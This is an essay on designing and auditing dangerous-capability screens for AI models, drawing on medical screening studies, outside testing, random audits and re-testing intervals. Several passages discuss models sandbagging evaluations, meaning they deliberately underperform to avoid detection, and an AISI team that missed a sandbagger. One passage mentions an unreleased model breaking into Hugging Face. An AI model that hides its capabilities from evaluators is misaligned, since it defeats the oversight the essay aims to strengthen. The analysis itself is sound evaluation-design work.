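At present, the developer is probably a more common source of distortion than the model. The developer often chooses the test, the cut-off and the amount of effort, and it pays for the safeguards and delays that follow a positive result. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 itself.

Such distortion doesn't require dishonesty. Suppose the hypothetical developer tries two versions of its first-stage screen, with independent errors, and keeps whichever result is more reassuring, sincerely believing that the other version was faulty. A dangerous model then reaches the experts only if it tests positive on both versions, so the screen's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.81 and the whole scheme misses 2.7 dangerous cases instead of 1.9.

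A developer can also change what counts as dangerous. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic did this to its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A model used to cross the threshold if it could significantly help people planning an attack, but now it must be able to replace the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists. He considers the new threshold strictly harder to cross, and criticises Anthropic for calling the change a clarification in the system card. A more precise threshold may be easier to test, but a developer that narrows a threshold as its models approach it should expect suspicion.

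Decisions about effort are just as hard to judge from outside. Anthropic may omit costly studies such as uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. When Anthropic skipped some manual tests of Opus 4.8 because it had a stronger model, Mowshowitz more or less accepted this reasoning, but he would have preferred that the company run them to stay in practice. Skipping such tests is a sensible way to save experts' time, but a developer that didn't want to know the results would give the same reason.

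### Fixed rules, outside testers and random checks

A developer that fixes its cut-off in advance, as OpenAI does, can still choose an easy test or put little effort into elicitation. It should therefore also fix the test version, the computing budget, the number of attempts and the treatment of refusals and cheating, and publish them or lodge them with an outside body. Fixed rules can still fail. With Sol, METR could have applied its standard rule for cheating and reported 11.3 hours without comment, but it judged that the rule no longer gave a meaningful answer. A fixed procedure should therefore require inadequate results to be referred to the experts, so that the developer gains nothing from a broken test.

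Outside testers don't pay for the safeguards, so they have less reason to prefer a negative result, but they depend on the developer for access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that Apollo and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. They propose three levels of access. At the lowest, testers can only question the model and receive little information about it, while at the highest they can examine its internal workings and train it. They suggest that the lowest level might be enough for a minor update. But testers at that level have less access than AISI's second team had in the first stage of the exercise. That team could examine the models' internal workings and still missed a sandbagger, so a negative result from the lowest level provides little protection against sandbagging.

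Testers with deeper access could leak a company's secrets or its methods for blocking misuse, and supervising them takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with controls already common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements.

Confidentiality agreements can weaken testers' independence. OpenAI gave METR a version of Sol with fewer restrictions and let it read the model's raw reasoning, but METR needed the company's approval to publish, as it had for an earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR says OpenAI's review of the Sol report was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change the report's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Even if every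 published report is accurate, readers can't know whether a developer has blocked others. A contract could let the developer remove technical secrets while guaranteeing the testers' right to publish their verdict.

Choosing models for expert testing at random takes away the developer's control over which ones get a closer look. Suppose an outside body draws 10% of the hypothetical developer's 73 negatives and sends them to the experts. The tests cost 365 units, but the net cost is only about 95 units per 100 cases after allowing for the dangerous cases they catch and the false positives they add. The results would also help to estimate how many dangerous models the screen misses.

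The effect on the developer's behaviour depends on the penalty. If lax screening wrongly clears a dangerous model, the developer saves the 500 units that safeguards would have cost. It has a 10% chance of facing an expert test, which has a 90% chance of catching the model. The penalty must therefore exceed 500 ÷ 0.09, or about 5,560 units, to make lax screening unprofitable on average. If the outside body tests half of the negatives, a penalty of about 1,110 units is enough. Testing half would probably be manageable for a developer that clears only a handful of models a year.

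The outside body should make the draw after the developer has submitted its final results, so that nobody can take extra care over the models that will be checked. A random draw doesn't stop a model from sandbagging, so the experts should also train each selected model on correct answers, as AISI's researchers did, before accepting that it can't do the task.

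## Measuring what the cheap screen missed

A developer can also use a random sample of negatives to estimate how many dangerous models its cheap screen misses. Every calculation so far has assumed a sensitivity of 0.90 for the invented screen, but a real developer has to measure its screen's sensitivity.

### Verification bias

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people for some condition and 100 test positive. Doctors then give the reference standard to all 100 and to 90 people chosen at random from the 900 who tested negative.

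| Invented figures | Screen positive | Screen negative |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 100 | 900 |
| Received the reference standard | 100 | 90 |
| Had the condition, among those | 40 | 2 |
| Estimated number with the condition, among all screened | 40 | 20 |

The screen caught 40 of the 42 verified cases, a sensitivity of 95%. But the 90 people who were verified after screening negative represent 900, so the 2 cases missed among them represent about 20. The screen therefore caught about 40 of 60 cases, or 67%. The same correction raises specificity from 59% (88 of 148) to about 94% (880 of 940). According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, studies that verify only positives also overestimate sensitivity and underestimate specificity.

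This error is verification bias, and scaling up the sample is the Begg-Greenes correction. It relies on the predictive values, which *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains are unbiased as long as the test result alone determines who gets the reference standard:

- Corrected sensitivity = PPV × positives / [PPV × positives + (1 − NPV) × negatives]

Among the verified cases here, the positive predictive value (PPV) is 40% and the negative predictive value (NPV) is 97.8%. If doctors instead verified the patients who screened negative but looked ill, they would find more disease than in a random sample of negatives, and applying that rate to all negatives would overstate the number of missed cases. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can close a case after a negative result or ask for a deep dive, and it would presumably request one for the models that worried it. A developer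 should keep the results of those deep dives separate from those of a random sample.

Many developers use several benchmarks at once. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version of the correction for three screening tests. A developer could apply it by sampling models from each combination of passes and fails.

The correction removes the bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty, because the estimate depends on the two people in the sample whom the screen missed. The estimated sensitivity would have been 80% if the sample had contained one miss and 57% if it had contained three. A 95% confidence interval for the miss rate among negatives implies a sensitivity between about 36% and 94%. A simulation study, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found the problem to be serious when there are few false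 negatives, as is usual with a good screen.

### Biopsies for men with normal results

The PSA test, which measures the blood level of a protein made by the prostate, had this problem for years. Doctors recommended a biopsy only to men whose level was above a cutoff, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre, so they knew little about cancer in men below it.

The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial filled the gap, although its main purpose was to test whether a drug called finasteride prevents prostate cancer. Researchers recruited 18,882 men aged 55 or over with a PSA of 3 or less and a normal physical examination, gave half of them a placebo, and tested everyone once a year. After seven years, they recommended a biopsy to every man without a diagnosis, whatever his test results. According to *Associations Between Polymorphisms in Genes Related to Oxidative Stress and DNA Repair*, each biopsy took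 at least six tissue samples.

In the placebo group, 2,950 men had this final biopsy after seven years in which their PSA never exceeded 4 and their examinations were normal. Of these, 449 (15.2%) had cancer. In 67 men (14.9% of those with cancer and 2.3% of all the men), the cancer was high-grade, meaning its cells looked more aggressive under the microscope. The risk of cancer rose steadily with PSA even within the normal range, from 6.6% of men with a PSA of 0.5 or less to 26.9% of those between 3.1 and 4.

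*Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level* (Ankerst, Chi and colleagues, 2005) used the placebo group to calculate the test's accuracy. A cut-off of 4.1 caught only 20.5% of cancers, with a specificity of 93.8%. Lowering it to 1.1 raised sensitivity to 83.4% but cut specificity to 38.9%. Only 65.2% of the men had a biopsy, so verification was still incomplete.

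With a sensitivity of 20.5%, the PSA test missed most cancers, but many of those would never have hurt anyone. Zepf, in *Tips from Other Journals*, relayed a caution that a cancer rate of 15% was not surprising, because autopsies often find prostate cancer in men who died of something else. Cancers in men with low PSA are also less likely to be clinically significant. Finding more of the harmless ones means more surgery for men who don't need it. When the NIH, the US medical research agency, announced the results, the lead researcher, Ian Thompson, said that doctors greatly needed better ways to predict which cancers require treatment.

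The test was also better at finding more serious cancers, so its sensitivity depends on which cancers count as cases. The area under its ROC curve was 0.678 for any cancer, 0.782 for high-grade cancer and 0.827 for the highest grades.

AI developers need to decide what counts as a miss before they audit anything. A team of experts with several weeks will nearly always find something the screen overlooked, such as a model that explains one laboratory step unusually well. This is a miss only if it puts the model over the capability threshold. If developers decide afterwards, they can dismiss an awkward finding as the equivalent of a harmless tumour, and critics can count every small surprise as a failure of the screen.

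### Interval cancers

Most programmes cannot offer an invasive test to thousands of people with normal results, so they wait and count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a negative screen and the next scheduled one. The Danish sensitivity figures given earlier come from this kind of follow-up.

Clark, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Interval cancers in a national colorectal screening programme*, matched Scotland's bowel screening records with its cancer registry. In roughly the first year of the current stool test, at a cut-off of 80 micrograms per gram, screening found 801 cancers. Another 548 appeared within two years of a negative result. If all 548 were misses, the test caught 59% of the cancers.

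Yet only about 1 in 1,040 of the 569,382 negative results preceded an interval cancer. Cancer is rare, so a person with a negative result was unlikely to have it, even though the test missed two cancers in five. Similarly, a developer may clear dozens of models without trouble and still have a poor screen.

Scotland's screening programme also missed cancers at other points. Doctors diagnosed 39 in people whose colonoscopy had found nothing, 72 in people who tested positive but had no recorded follow-up, and 802 in people who never returned the kit. Screening found only 35% of the cancers in the invited population. The AI equivalents are dangerous models that the experts cleared, that the screen flagged but nobody examined, or that were never screened, such as internal prototypes. A developer that audits only the models that tested negative on the screen will overlook all of these.

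Ribbing Wilén, Saraste and Blom (2022), in *Interval cancers in a population-based screening program for colorectal cancer*, did a similar study in Stockholm and Gotland, where the cut-off was 40 for women and 80 for men. Screening found 257 cancers, and 124 appeared after a negative test, so sensitivity was 68% overall, 75% in women and 62% in men. They estimated that a cut-off of 80 for everyone would have lowered overall sensitivity to 59%, the same as in Scotland, although the two programmes used different brands of test and invited different age groups.

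The measured sensitivity depends heavily on the length of follow-up. Of the 134 interval cancers in the Swedish study, including 10 that followed a positive test, 39 appeared in the first year and 95 in the second. Researchers who stopped counting after a year would have estimated the sensitivity at 87% or more.

Interval cancers are an imperfect measure even after two years. Clark and colleagues note that some missed cancers cause no symptoms in that time, and that some people die of other causes first, so sensitivity looks too high. Other tumours were still precancerous at the time of the test, which makes sensitivity look too low.

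For AI, the equivalent of an interval cancer is a cleared model that later turns out to be dangerous. The unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face resembles one, since the company had underestimated it. Developers should record such cases as likely misses and look up how each model scored on the screen. But a period without incidents is much weaker evidence than two years without cancer. A tumour usually grows until it causes symptoms, whereas a model's dangerous ability has no effect until somebody uses it, and a competent attacker would try to hide that use. AI also has no equivalent of Scotland's cancer registry, which records nearly every case.

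A developer that has experts examine positives but only watches negatives for later problems is using two reference standards. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better standard for positives leads to overestimates of both sensitivity and specificity. One of its examples is a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had the definitive X-ray test. For the other 74, researchers relied on follow-up, which showed no evidence of a clot.

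### Auditing the negatives

If experts examine only the models that the screen flagged, its sensitivity will look perfect however bad it is. An audit of the negatives can correct this, and the invented developer could run one as follows:

1. It writes down what will count as a miss.
2. Once all the scores are final, an outside body draws 10 of the 73 negatives at random.
3. The developer mixes them with the 27 positives and gives the experts all 37 without saying which are which.
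4. It scales up any misses with the Begg-Greenes correction.

The third step matters because experts who know that a model passed the screen may give up on it sooner.

The experts will most likely find no misses, but that is weaker evidence of a low miss rate than it seems. The table gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence after a given number of audits with no misses, assuming that the experts recognise every dangerous model. The calculation is the same as for a run of failed attempts at a task.

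| Audits with no misses | Highest plausible miss rate among negatives |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 175 | 1.7% |

A miss rate of 26% would mean that 19 of the 73 negatives were dangerous. Since 9 of the positives were dangerous, the screen's sensitivity could be anywhere from 32%, if it missed those 19, to 100%, if it missed none. The last row matches the 1.7% risk above which the invented developer should refer a case. Showing that the risk among its negatives is below that level would take 8,750 units and more than two batches' worth of negatives.

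The developer can expect to find more misses with 10 audits by drawing most of them from the highest-scoring negatives. In the invented example, cases scoring between 40 and 59 make up 28 of the 73 negatives but contain four-fifths of the misses. Drawing 8 audits from that band and 2 from the lower one raises the expected number of misses found from 0.12 to 0.22. The developer then has to weight each result by the number of cases it represents, about 3.5 in the upper band and 23 in the lower. The lower band still needs some audits, because a model that refused the questions or sandbagged could have scored close to zero.

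In an audit, the expert test's false positives can outnumber the screen's real misses. Suppose the developer gives the expert test to all 73 negatives. On average it catches 0.9 of the 1 dangerous model and wrongly flags 3.6 of the 72 harmless ones. If the developer accepts every result, it will estimate the screen's sensitivity at 67% instead of 90%. Only one in five of the apparent misses is real, so the developer should have a second team examine each apparent miss, preferably with different methods. If that team is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, about 82% of the misses it confirms will be real.

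Blind spots that the experts share with the screen are harder to fix, because auditing more models won't reveal them. Ten audits with much better elicitation than the screen are probably more useful than thirty that use the screen's methods.

Even so, no single developer will soon have 59 clean audits of serious models. An outside body could combine audits from several companies, but the companies would have to agree to use the same screen. The combined audits would measure the screen's average performance, which may hide a developer that runs it badly.

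### Why old audits may not apply to new models

The developer could also build up a sample over several years, but a test's accuracy can change with the mix of cases, which medical researchers call a spectrum effect. The Swedish stool test caught 75% of cancers in the lower part of the bowel and 52% of those higher up, which made up about a third of the total. If two-thirds had been higher up, the same test and cut-offs would have caught about 60% of all the cancers instead of 68%.

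AI models change faster than bowel cancers do, so a screen's measured sensitivity can go out of date sooner. Suppose a set of biology questions catches 90% of the models that are dangerous because of what they know, but only 50% of those that are dangerous because they can work through a long project with tools (invented figures). While all the dangerous models are of the first kind, audits will show a sensitivity of about 90%. When half are of the second kind, the same questions will have a sensitivity of about 70%.

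Old audits can also make the screen look more reliable than it is on new models, because models far below the threshold are easy to clear correctly. Forty clean audits of weak models are therefore little evidence about a new one that scores just under the cut-off. But PSA separates the most aggressive cancers from other cases better than it does mild ones, and a screen may likewise catch a model far over the threshold more easily than one barely over it. If new models exceed the threshold by a wide margin, old audits could understate the screen's sensitivity. A developer can't tell in advance which effect will be larger, so it should report audits separately for each generation of models and rely mainly on the latest.

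Spectrum effects are a particular problem for a proposal by Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. Because uplift trials can take months, they suggest using past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then forecasting the uplift of new versions from their scores. Developers would run human trials only for spot checks and for models whose forecast exceeds a set limit. The spot checks would audit this two-stage screen. Because the forecasts depend on data from older models, the checks need to be random and to include recent models with low forecasts.

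### A laboratory trial that disagreed with the benchmarks

An audit is only as reliable as the expert test it uses. For biology, the closest thing to a reference standard is probably an uplift trial in a real laboratory, and the results of the largest one published so far did not match the benchmarks.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks using harmless materials. Three of the tasks made up the core of the workflow for building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The volunteers received objectives but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant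 ones.

The study randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each person was in.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (main outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% |
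| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

That is 4 people against 5 on the main outcome, which is no evidence of a difference. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant among everyone enrolled. Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

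After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The benchmarks had suggested a larger effect. Hong and colleagues chose these models because they led on tests including ProtocolQA and the Virology Capabilities Test. They don't list the scores, but they cite research in which leading models beat experts on questions about biological knowledge, protocols and troubleshooting. Models did less well on some benchmarks, such as OpenAI's short-answer version of ProtocolQA.

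Either the benchmarks gave a false positive or the trial was too insensitive to confirm a true one. There is a strong case for the second explanation. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the real rates were far lower. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the 6.6% rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. These are the trial's sensitivities as an expert test, and both are well below the invented 0.90. Someone who thought the models equally likely to double the odds or make no difference should lower the probability of a doubling only from 50% to about 40% after this result.

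The volunteers may also have got less from the models than they could have. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to look at. But people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task.

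The trial does rule out some large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect a safety study might look for, and the upper end of the trial's 95% range for the main outcome is 2.62 times the internet-only rate. The benchmarks were therefore a false positive for the claim that mid-2025 models would make untrained novices several times more likely to finish this work in eight weeks. The trial was too insensitive to show whether they were also a false positive for a doubling, or for people with more skill, more time or better tools. Hong and colleagues themselves caution against using it to estimate the worst case. It also provides little evidence about GPT-5, which the volunteers could use for only about the last two weeks, and none about the models of 2026.

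A developer should therefore not treat this trial as clearing the models or as proof that the screen's specificity is poor. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95% power, meaning a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern. Detecting a doubling of the odds of success with that power would take about 550 people in each group if the success rate without AI stayed at 6.6%. A trial whose main outcome was progress through the intermediate steps would probably need fewer people, since far more people complete some steps than finish all of them.

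The trial can't show what the benchmarks missed either, because Hong and colleagues tested only models with high scores. Finding out would require a third group of volunteers using a model that had scored low enough on the benchmarks to be cleared.

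## Setting the interval before the next test

A harmless model may become harmful after its developer clears it, so the developer has to decide when to test it again. Screening programmes make the same decision about everyone with a negative result. A well-chosen interval can partly make up for a mediocre test.

### Why doctors repeat a modest test

A stool test that misses a cancer this year may find it next year, which helps if the cancer is still treatable by then. Sojourn time is the period in which a test could detect a disease before it causes symptoms. Repeat testing works when the interval between tests is short compared with the sojourn time.

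Suppose people take a test once a year, it finds 60% of detectable cancers each time, and its misses are independent (invented figures). A cancer with a sojourn time of three years gets three tests and has a 94% chance of being found by at least one. If the sojourn time is six months, half of the cancers are never detectable on the day of a test, so the programme finds 30% of them. Repeated screening is therefore best at finding slow-growing cancers, which tend to be less dangerous.

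*Faecal immunochemical tests (FIT) versus colonoscopy for surveillance after screening and polypectomy* (Cross, Wooldrage and colleagues, 2018) measured how much repeating a test adds. The researchers offered a stool test each year for three years to people in England who were at intermediate risk of cancer after having bowel growths removed. Anyone who tested positive in the first two years could have an early colonoscopy, and everyone else could have one at three years. The researchers found 29 cancers among the 5,225 people who had an examination. Their cut-off for a positive test was 40 micrograms per gram, and they also calculated what a cut-off of 10 would have found.

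| Cut-off and number of tests | Cancers found (of 29) | Sensitivity | Specificity | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, one test | 8 | 27.6% | 94.1% | 309 |
| 40, two tests | 15 | 51.7% | 89.9% | 527 |
| 40, three tests | 17 | 58.6% | 86.4% | 705 |
| 10, one test | 15 | 51.7% | 86.2% | 718 |
| 10, three tests | 21 | 72.4% | 71.1% | 1,500 |

Repetition more than doubled sensitivity at the cut-off of 40 but lowered specificity, as the either-positive rule usually does. Two tests at 40 found 15 cancers, as many as one test at 10, with about a quarter fewer false positives, but 7 of the 15 were found only on the later test. Repetition also depends on people coming back. Of the 12 cancers that three rounds at 40 missed, 7 were in people who hadn't completed all three tests.

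The alternative was to skip the stool tests and give everyone a colonoscopy at three years. Cross and colleagues estimated that, even at the lower cut-off, yearly stool tests would reduce the number of colonoscopies by 71% but miss 28% of the cancers. Compared with stool tests with a cut-off of 40, colonoscopy for everyone would cost about £181,000 for each extra cancer it found.

All these percentages are based on 29 cancers and on the assumption that all 29 were present from the first year. If some developed later, the first test could not have found them, and its true sensitivity was higher than 27.6%.

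### Why the same cases slip through again

The results for advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal growths that can turn into cancer, are more reliable because there were 440 of them in people without cancer. The first test at 40 found 17.0%. If misses were independent, three tests would have found about 43%, but they found 33.4%. The second test caught 10.2% of the growths the first had missed, presumably because the first had already found those that bled freely. If many of the growths had got bigger between tests, the later tests should have found a larger share than the first, but they found a smaller one.

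Repeated tests can also miss the same kind of cancer every time. Three of the 29 cancers were of rare types, and the stool tests found none of them even at the cut-off of 10. Cross and colleagues also mention earlier screening data in which some people repeatedly got false positives.

If a developer repeats an AI test unchanged, it will probably miss the same models even more consistently, so a repeat needs new tasks or better elicitation to add much.

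### What triggers a new test in AI

A patient's body changes between tests, whereas an AI model's weights stay fixed after training. But people keep finding better ways to use the model, and those improvements can be large, as the hacking tests described earlier showed. The developer also trains new models, which may be more dangerous than any it has cleared. A re-testing rule therefore has to cover both new models and better ways to use existing ones.

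| Policy | Change that triggers new testing | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR's template | 4 times the effective compute of the last model tested | 6 months |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | 4 times the effective compute, judged from automated tests | 6 months' worth of better methods |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A public model "significantly more capable" than those already analysed | A Risk Report every 3 to 6 months |

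Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. A new model has four times the effective compute of an older one if it performs as well as the older model would have with four times the training compute. A trigger based on effective compute brings the next test forward when progress is faster. A calendar limit doesn't adjust in this way, but it accounts for better prompts and tools, which may improve a model without a large training run. METR includes its six-month limit for this reason.

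Neither measure is exact. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described measuring effective compute as an open research question, and said the company used calendar time to account for better methods because it had no metric for them.

Anthropic has since dropped the numerical trigger. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits it to publishing a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. Each report has to include evaluation results for every model it covers, but Anthropic sets no maximum age for those results, so a new report could include old scores for an old model. Anthropic also judges for itself what counts as "significantly". An outsider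 with the right data could have checked whether Anthropic had followed the earlier fourfold rule, even though that rule was imprecise.

Developers can also test during training. In remarks for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Anthropic said that it tested for dangerous capabilities "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve". Under its 2025 policy, if a model needed stronger security that wasn't yet in place, Anthropic would monitor any new model in training and pause training once the new model's capabilities matched those of the old one. METR's template requires the developer to write a case before each major scale-up that the next round of training won't take the model past a threshold without the right safeguards. A third party must approve the case.

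Screening many checkpoints also produces false alarms. The invented screen has a specificity of 0.80, so if its errors were independent, a harmless model tested at five checkpoints would have a 67% chance of at least one positive. Errors on checkpoints of the same model are probably strongly correlated, which would lower that figure. Even so, a developer might repeat the screen after a surprising positive before interrupting the experts.

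### Testing often or testing well

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set an interval of three months, which the company later found too short. In a review of the first year, posted on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026), it admitted finishing one round of tests three days late and said the extra time had improved the elicitation. It then doubled the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The policy's changelog adds that the three-month cycle had pushed teams towards frequent evaluations at the expense of more comprehensive ones and better methods.

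A short calculation shows when this is a good exchange. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a random moment between two rounds of testing, and each later round catches it with the same sensitivity, independently of the others. Then:

- Average delay before detection = interval × (1 / sensitivity − 1/2)

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a six-month interval, the average delay is 3.7 months. With rushed tests every three months and a sensitivity of 0.50, it is 4.5 months. Quarterly testing detects the danger sooner only if its sensitivity stays above about 0.58. If repeated misses are correlated, as with the adenomas, the rushed tests would need a higher sensitivity than that. Anthropic's decision was sensible if the shorter cycle made its tests much less sensitive, but it hasn't published figures that would show whether it did.

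The costs of testing and delay also affect the best interval. If the tests catch every dangerous model, the total cost is lowest when:

- Interval = √[2 × cost of one round / (models becoming dangerous per month × cost of each month's delay)]

Suppose the invented developer pays 1,200 units to re-test its cleared models, one of them becomes dangerous every three months, and a miss costs 5,000 units over a year, or about 417 a month. The best interval is then 4.2 months. Testing every six months instead raises the total cost by only about 7%, so the developer doesn't need to follow the exact figure. If the harm is ten times as great, the best interval falls to about 1.3 months. The developer could hardly repeat thorough expert testing that often, so it would have to rely on frequent cheap screens and a wide safety margin.

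### Leaving room for growth between tests

A safety margin is the distance between the capability threshold and a lower warning level at which the developer starts to act. Without one, a model just under the threshold today could be well over it before the next test. If ability grows at a steady rate, the margin needed is:

- Margin = 2^(months between tests / months per doubling)

Suppose the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four months. If tests are six months apart, that length grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, between tests. A developer that sets its threshold at tasks that take a skilled person 20 hours (a made-up figure) should therefore act when a model can do tasks that take about 7 hours.

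That margin covers only the time until the next test begins. If the test takes a month and the safeguards take another two, the margin must cover nine months, which requires a factor of 4.8 and a warning level of about 4 hours. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month of the trigger, so the extra time is not negligible.

The calculation depends heavily on the doubling time. Six months of growth is a factor of 4 if the doubling time is three months, but only 1.8 if it is seven. The calculation also assumes that danger increases in step with task length and that ability grows smoothly, although a new model can bring several months' progress at once. The four-month figure describes the best models over time, which benefit from both new training and better tools. It probably overstates the growth of a single existing model, because only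 the tools can improve.

Measurement error may matter more than growth. Under METR's usual rule for handling cheating, the upper end of the uncertainty interval for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.5 times the estimate. Allowing for an error of that size as well as six months' growth would lower the warning level from 7 hours to 2. Most leading models would probably exceed that level, so it would no longer help the developer choose which ones to examine.

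Anthropic had a similar difficulty. Its first policy mentioned a sixfold buffer in effective compute between current models and a threshold. A developer that tests at every fourfold increase would have had a factor of 1.5 to spare. But Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one domain weren't designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict buffers with confidence. It thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale.

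The 2025 policy instead called for informal forecasts of how much models would improve before the next full round of tests. It also included a margin in case someone made a model more dangerous by stealing it or by customising it through Anthropic's own products. If a model was just below a threshold, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the safeguards were ready. This last option is attractive because it widens the developer's margin relative to the next step without requiring more accurate forecasts.

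### How late a test detects a crossing

These margins assume that a test detects a model as soon as it passes the warning level. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what happens when detection is less reliable. They put danger on a single scale and suppose that a developer has tests for different levels. A model always fails tests above its true level and may also fail tests below it, because the tests are imperfect. The developer estimates the danger as the highest level the model has demonstrated.

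Only the tests between the threshold and the model's true level can reveal that it has crossed the threshold. Those below the threshold are too easy to show it, and those above the true level are too hard for the model to pass. Write r for the test sensitivity rate, which measures how well the tests cover each unit of the scale, and d for how far the model is past the threshold. If r is constant:

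- Chance of detecting the crossing = 1 − e^(−r × d)

At a rate of 2 per unit, the developer has a 63% chance of detecting a model half a unit past the threshold, an 86% chance of detecting one a full unit past it, and no chance of detecting one that has only just reached the threshold. If danger rises by one unit per time step, the average delay is half a step. At a rate of 0.5, the average delay is about 1.5 steps, and the chance of detecting a model one unit past the threshold is 39%.

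This delay adds to the margin. At a rate of 2, a model has to be 1.5 units past the warning level before the developer has a 95% chance of noticing. If we assume for illustration that one unit is a doubling of task length, 1.5 units is another factor of 2.8. Together with six months' growth, this makes the total margin a factor of 8, which lowers the warning level for the 20-hour threshold to 2.5 hours. With weaker tests, at a rate of 0.5, the model would have to be 6 units past the warning level for the same chance of detection, and that factor of 64 is too large for any practical margin to cover.

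The formula also assumes that misses at different levels are independent and that a positive result is always right. If poor tools spoil every test, or the model sandbags on all of them, going further past the threshold will make detection much less likely than the formula implies. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are strong and unlikely to hold in practice, and explain why the rate would be hard to derive from published evaluations. The 63% and 86% are therefore best read as an illustration of how delay works, and a developer shouldn't quote them as the accuracy of its own tests.

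The model is more useful for deciding where to put the tests. In one simulation the threshold is at level 5, and coverage falls to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if the evaluators ran out of money for harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing altogether is about 10% if coverage below level 6 is strong and about 40% if it is weak. If the threshold is moved up into the poorly covered range, the chance rises above 80%. Developers therefore have reason to build tests harder than their threshold, because those tests catch a model that crossed it unnoticed.

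Putting all the money into hard tests is also a mistake, because the developer would not see danger rising towards the threshold and might conclude that it was far off. If the developer tests only near its current estimate, it will fall behind, because each underestimate leads it to aim the next tests too low. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests near the estimated frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They also advise starting early, since a developer that waits has to build more in less time and knows less about how fast the danger is growing.

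### After a late finding

When a screening programme finds a cancer late, it can still call the patient back, though the treatment may be harder and less likely to work. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also still act after a late finding. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could block certain responses, switch users to a less capable model in one domain, or withdraw the model entirely. These measures prevent further harm but don't undo harm that has already happened.

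A developer that has published a model's weights can't do any of this, because other people have copies and can run them or remove their safeguards without its permission. Anthropic noted in the 2025 policy that passing the required safeguard tests might be difficult or impossible for a model with released weights, because further training removes the safeguards so easily. Theft has much the same effect, except that the developer doesn't choose when it happens.

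For a published model, treatment is useful only before release, so the margin has to cover the whole time people will use the model, not just the months until the next test. Suppose, for illustration, that better tools alone double what a fixed model can do each year. A hosted model tested every six months would then need a 1.4-fold margin, while a published model that people use for three years would need an 8-fold margin.

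Re-testing a published model can still be worthwhile, because a late positive can give the people who defend against attacks some warning. It also shows how far the developer's margin fell short, which should make the developer more careful about publishing the next model.
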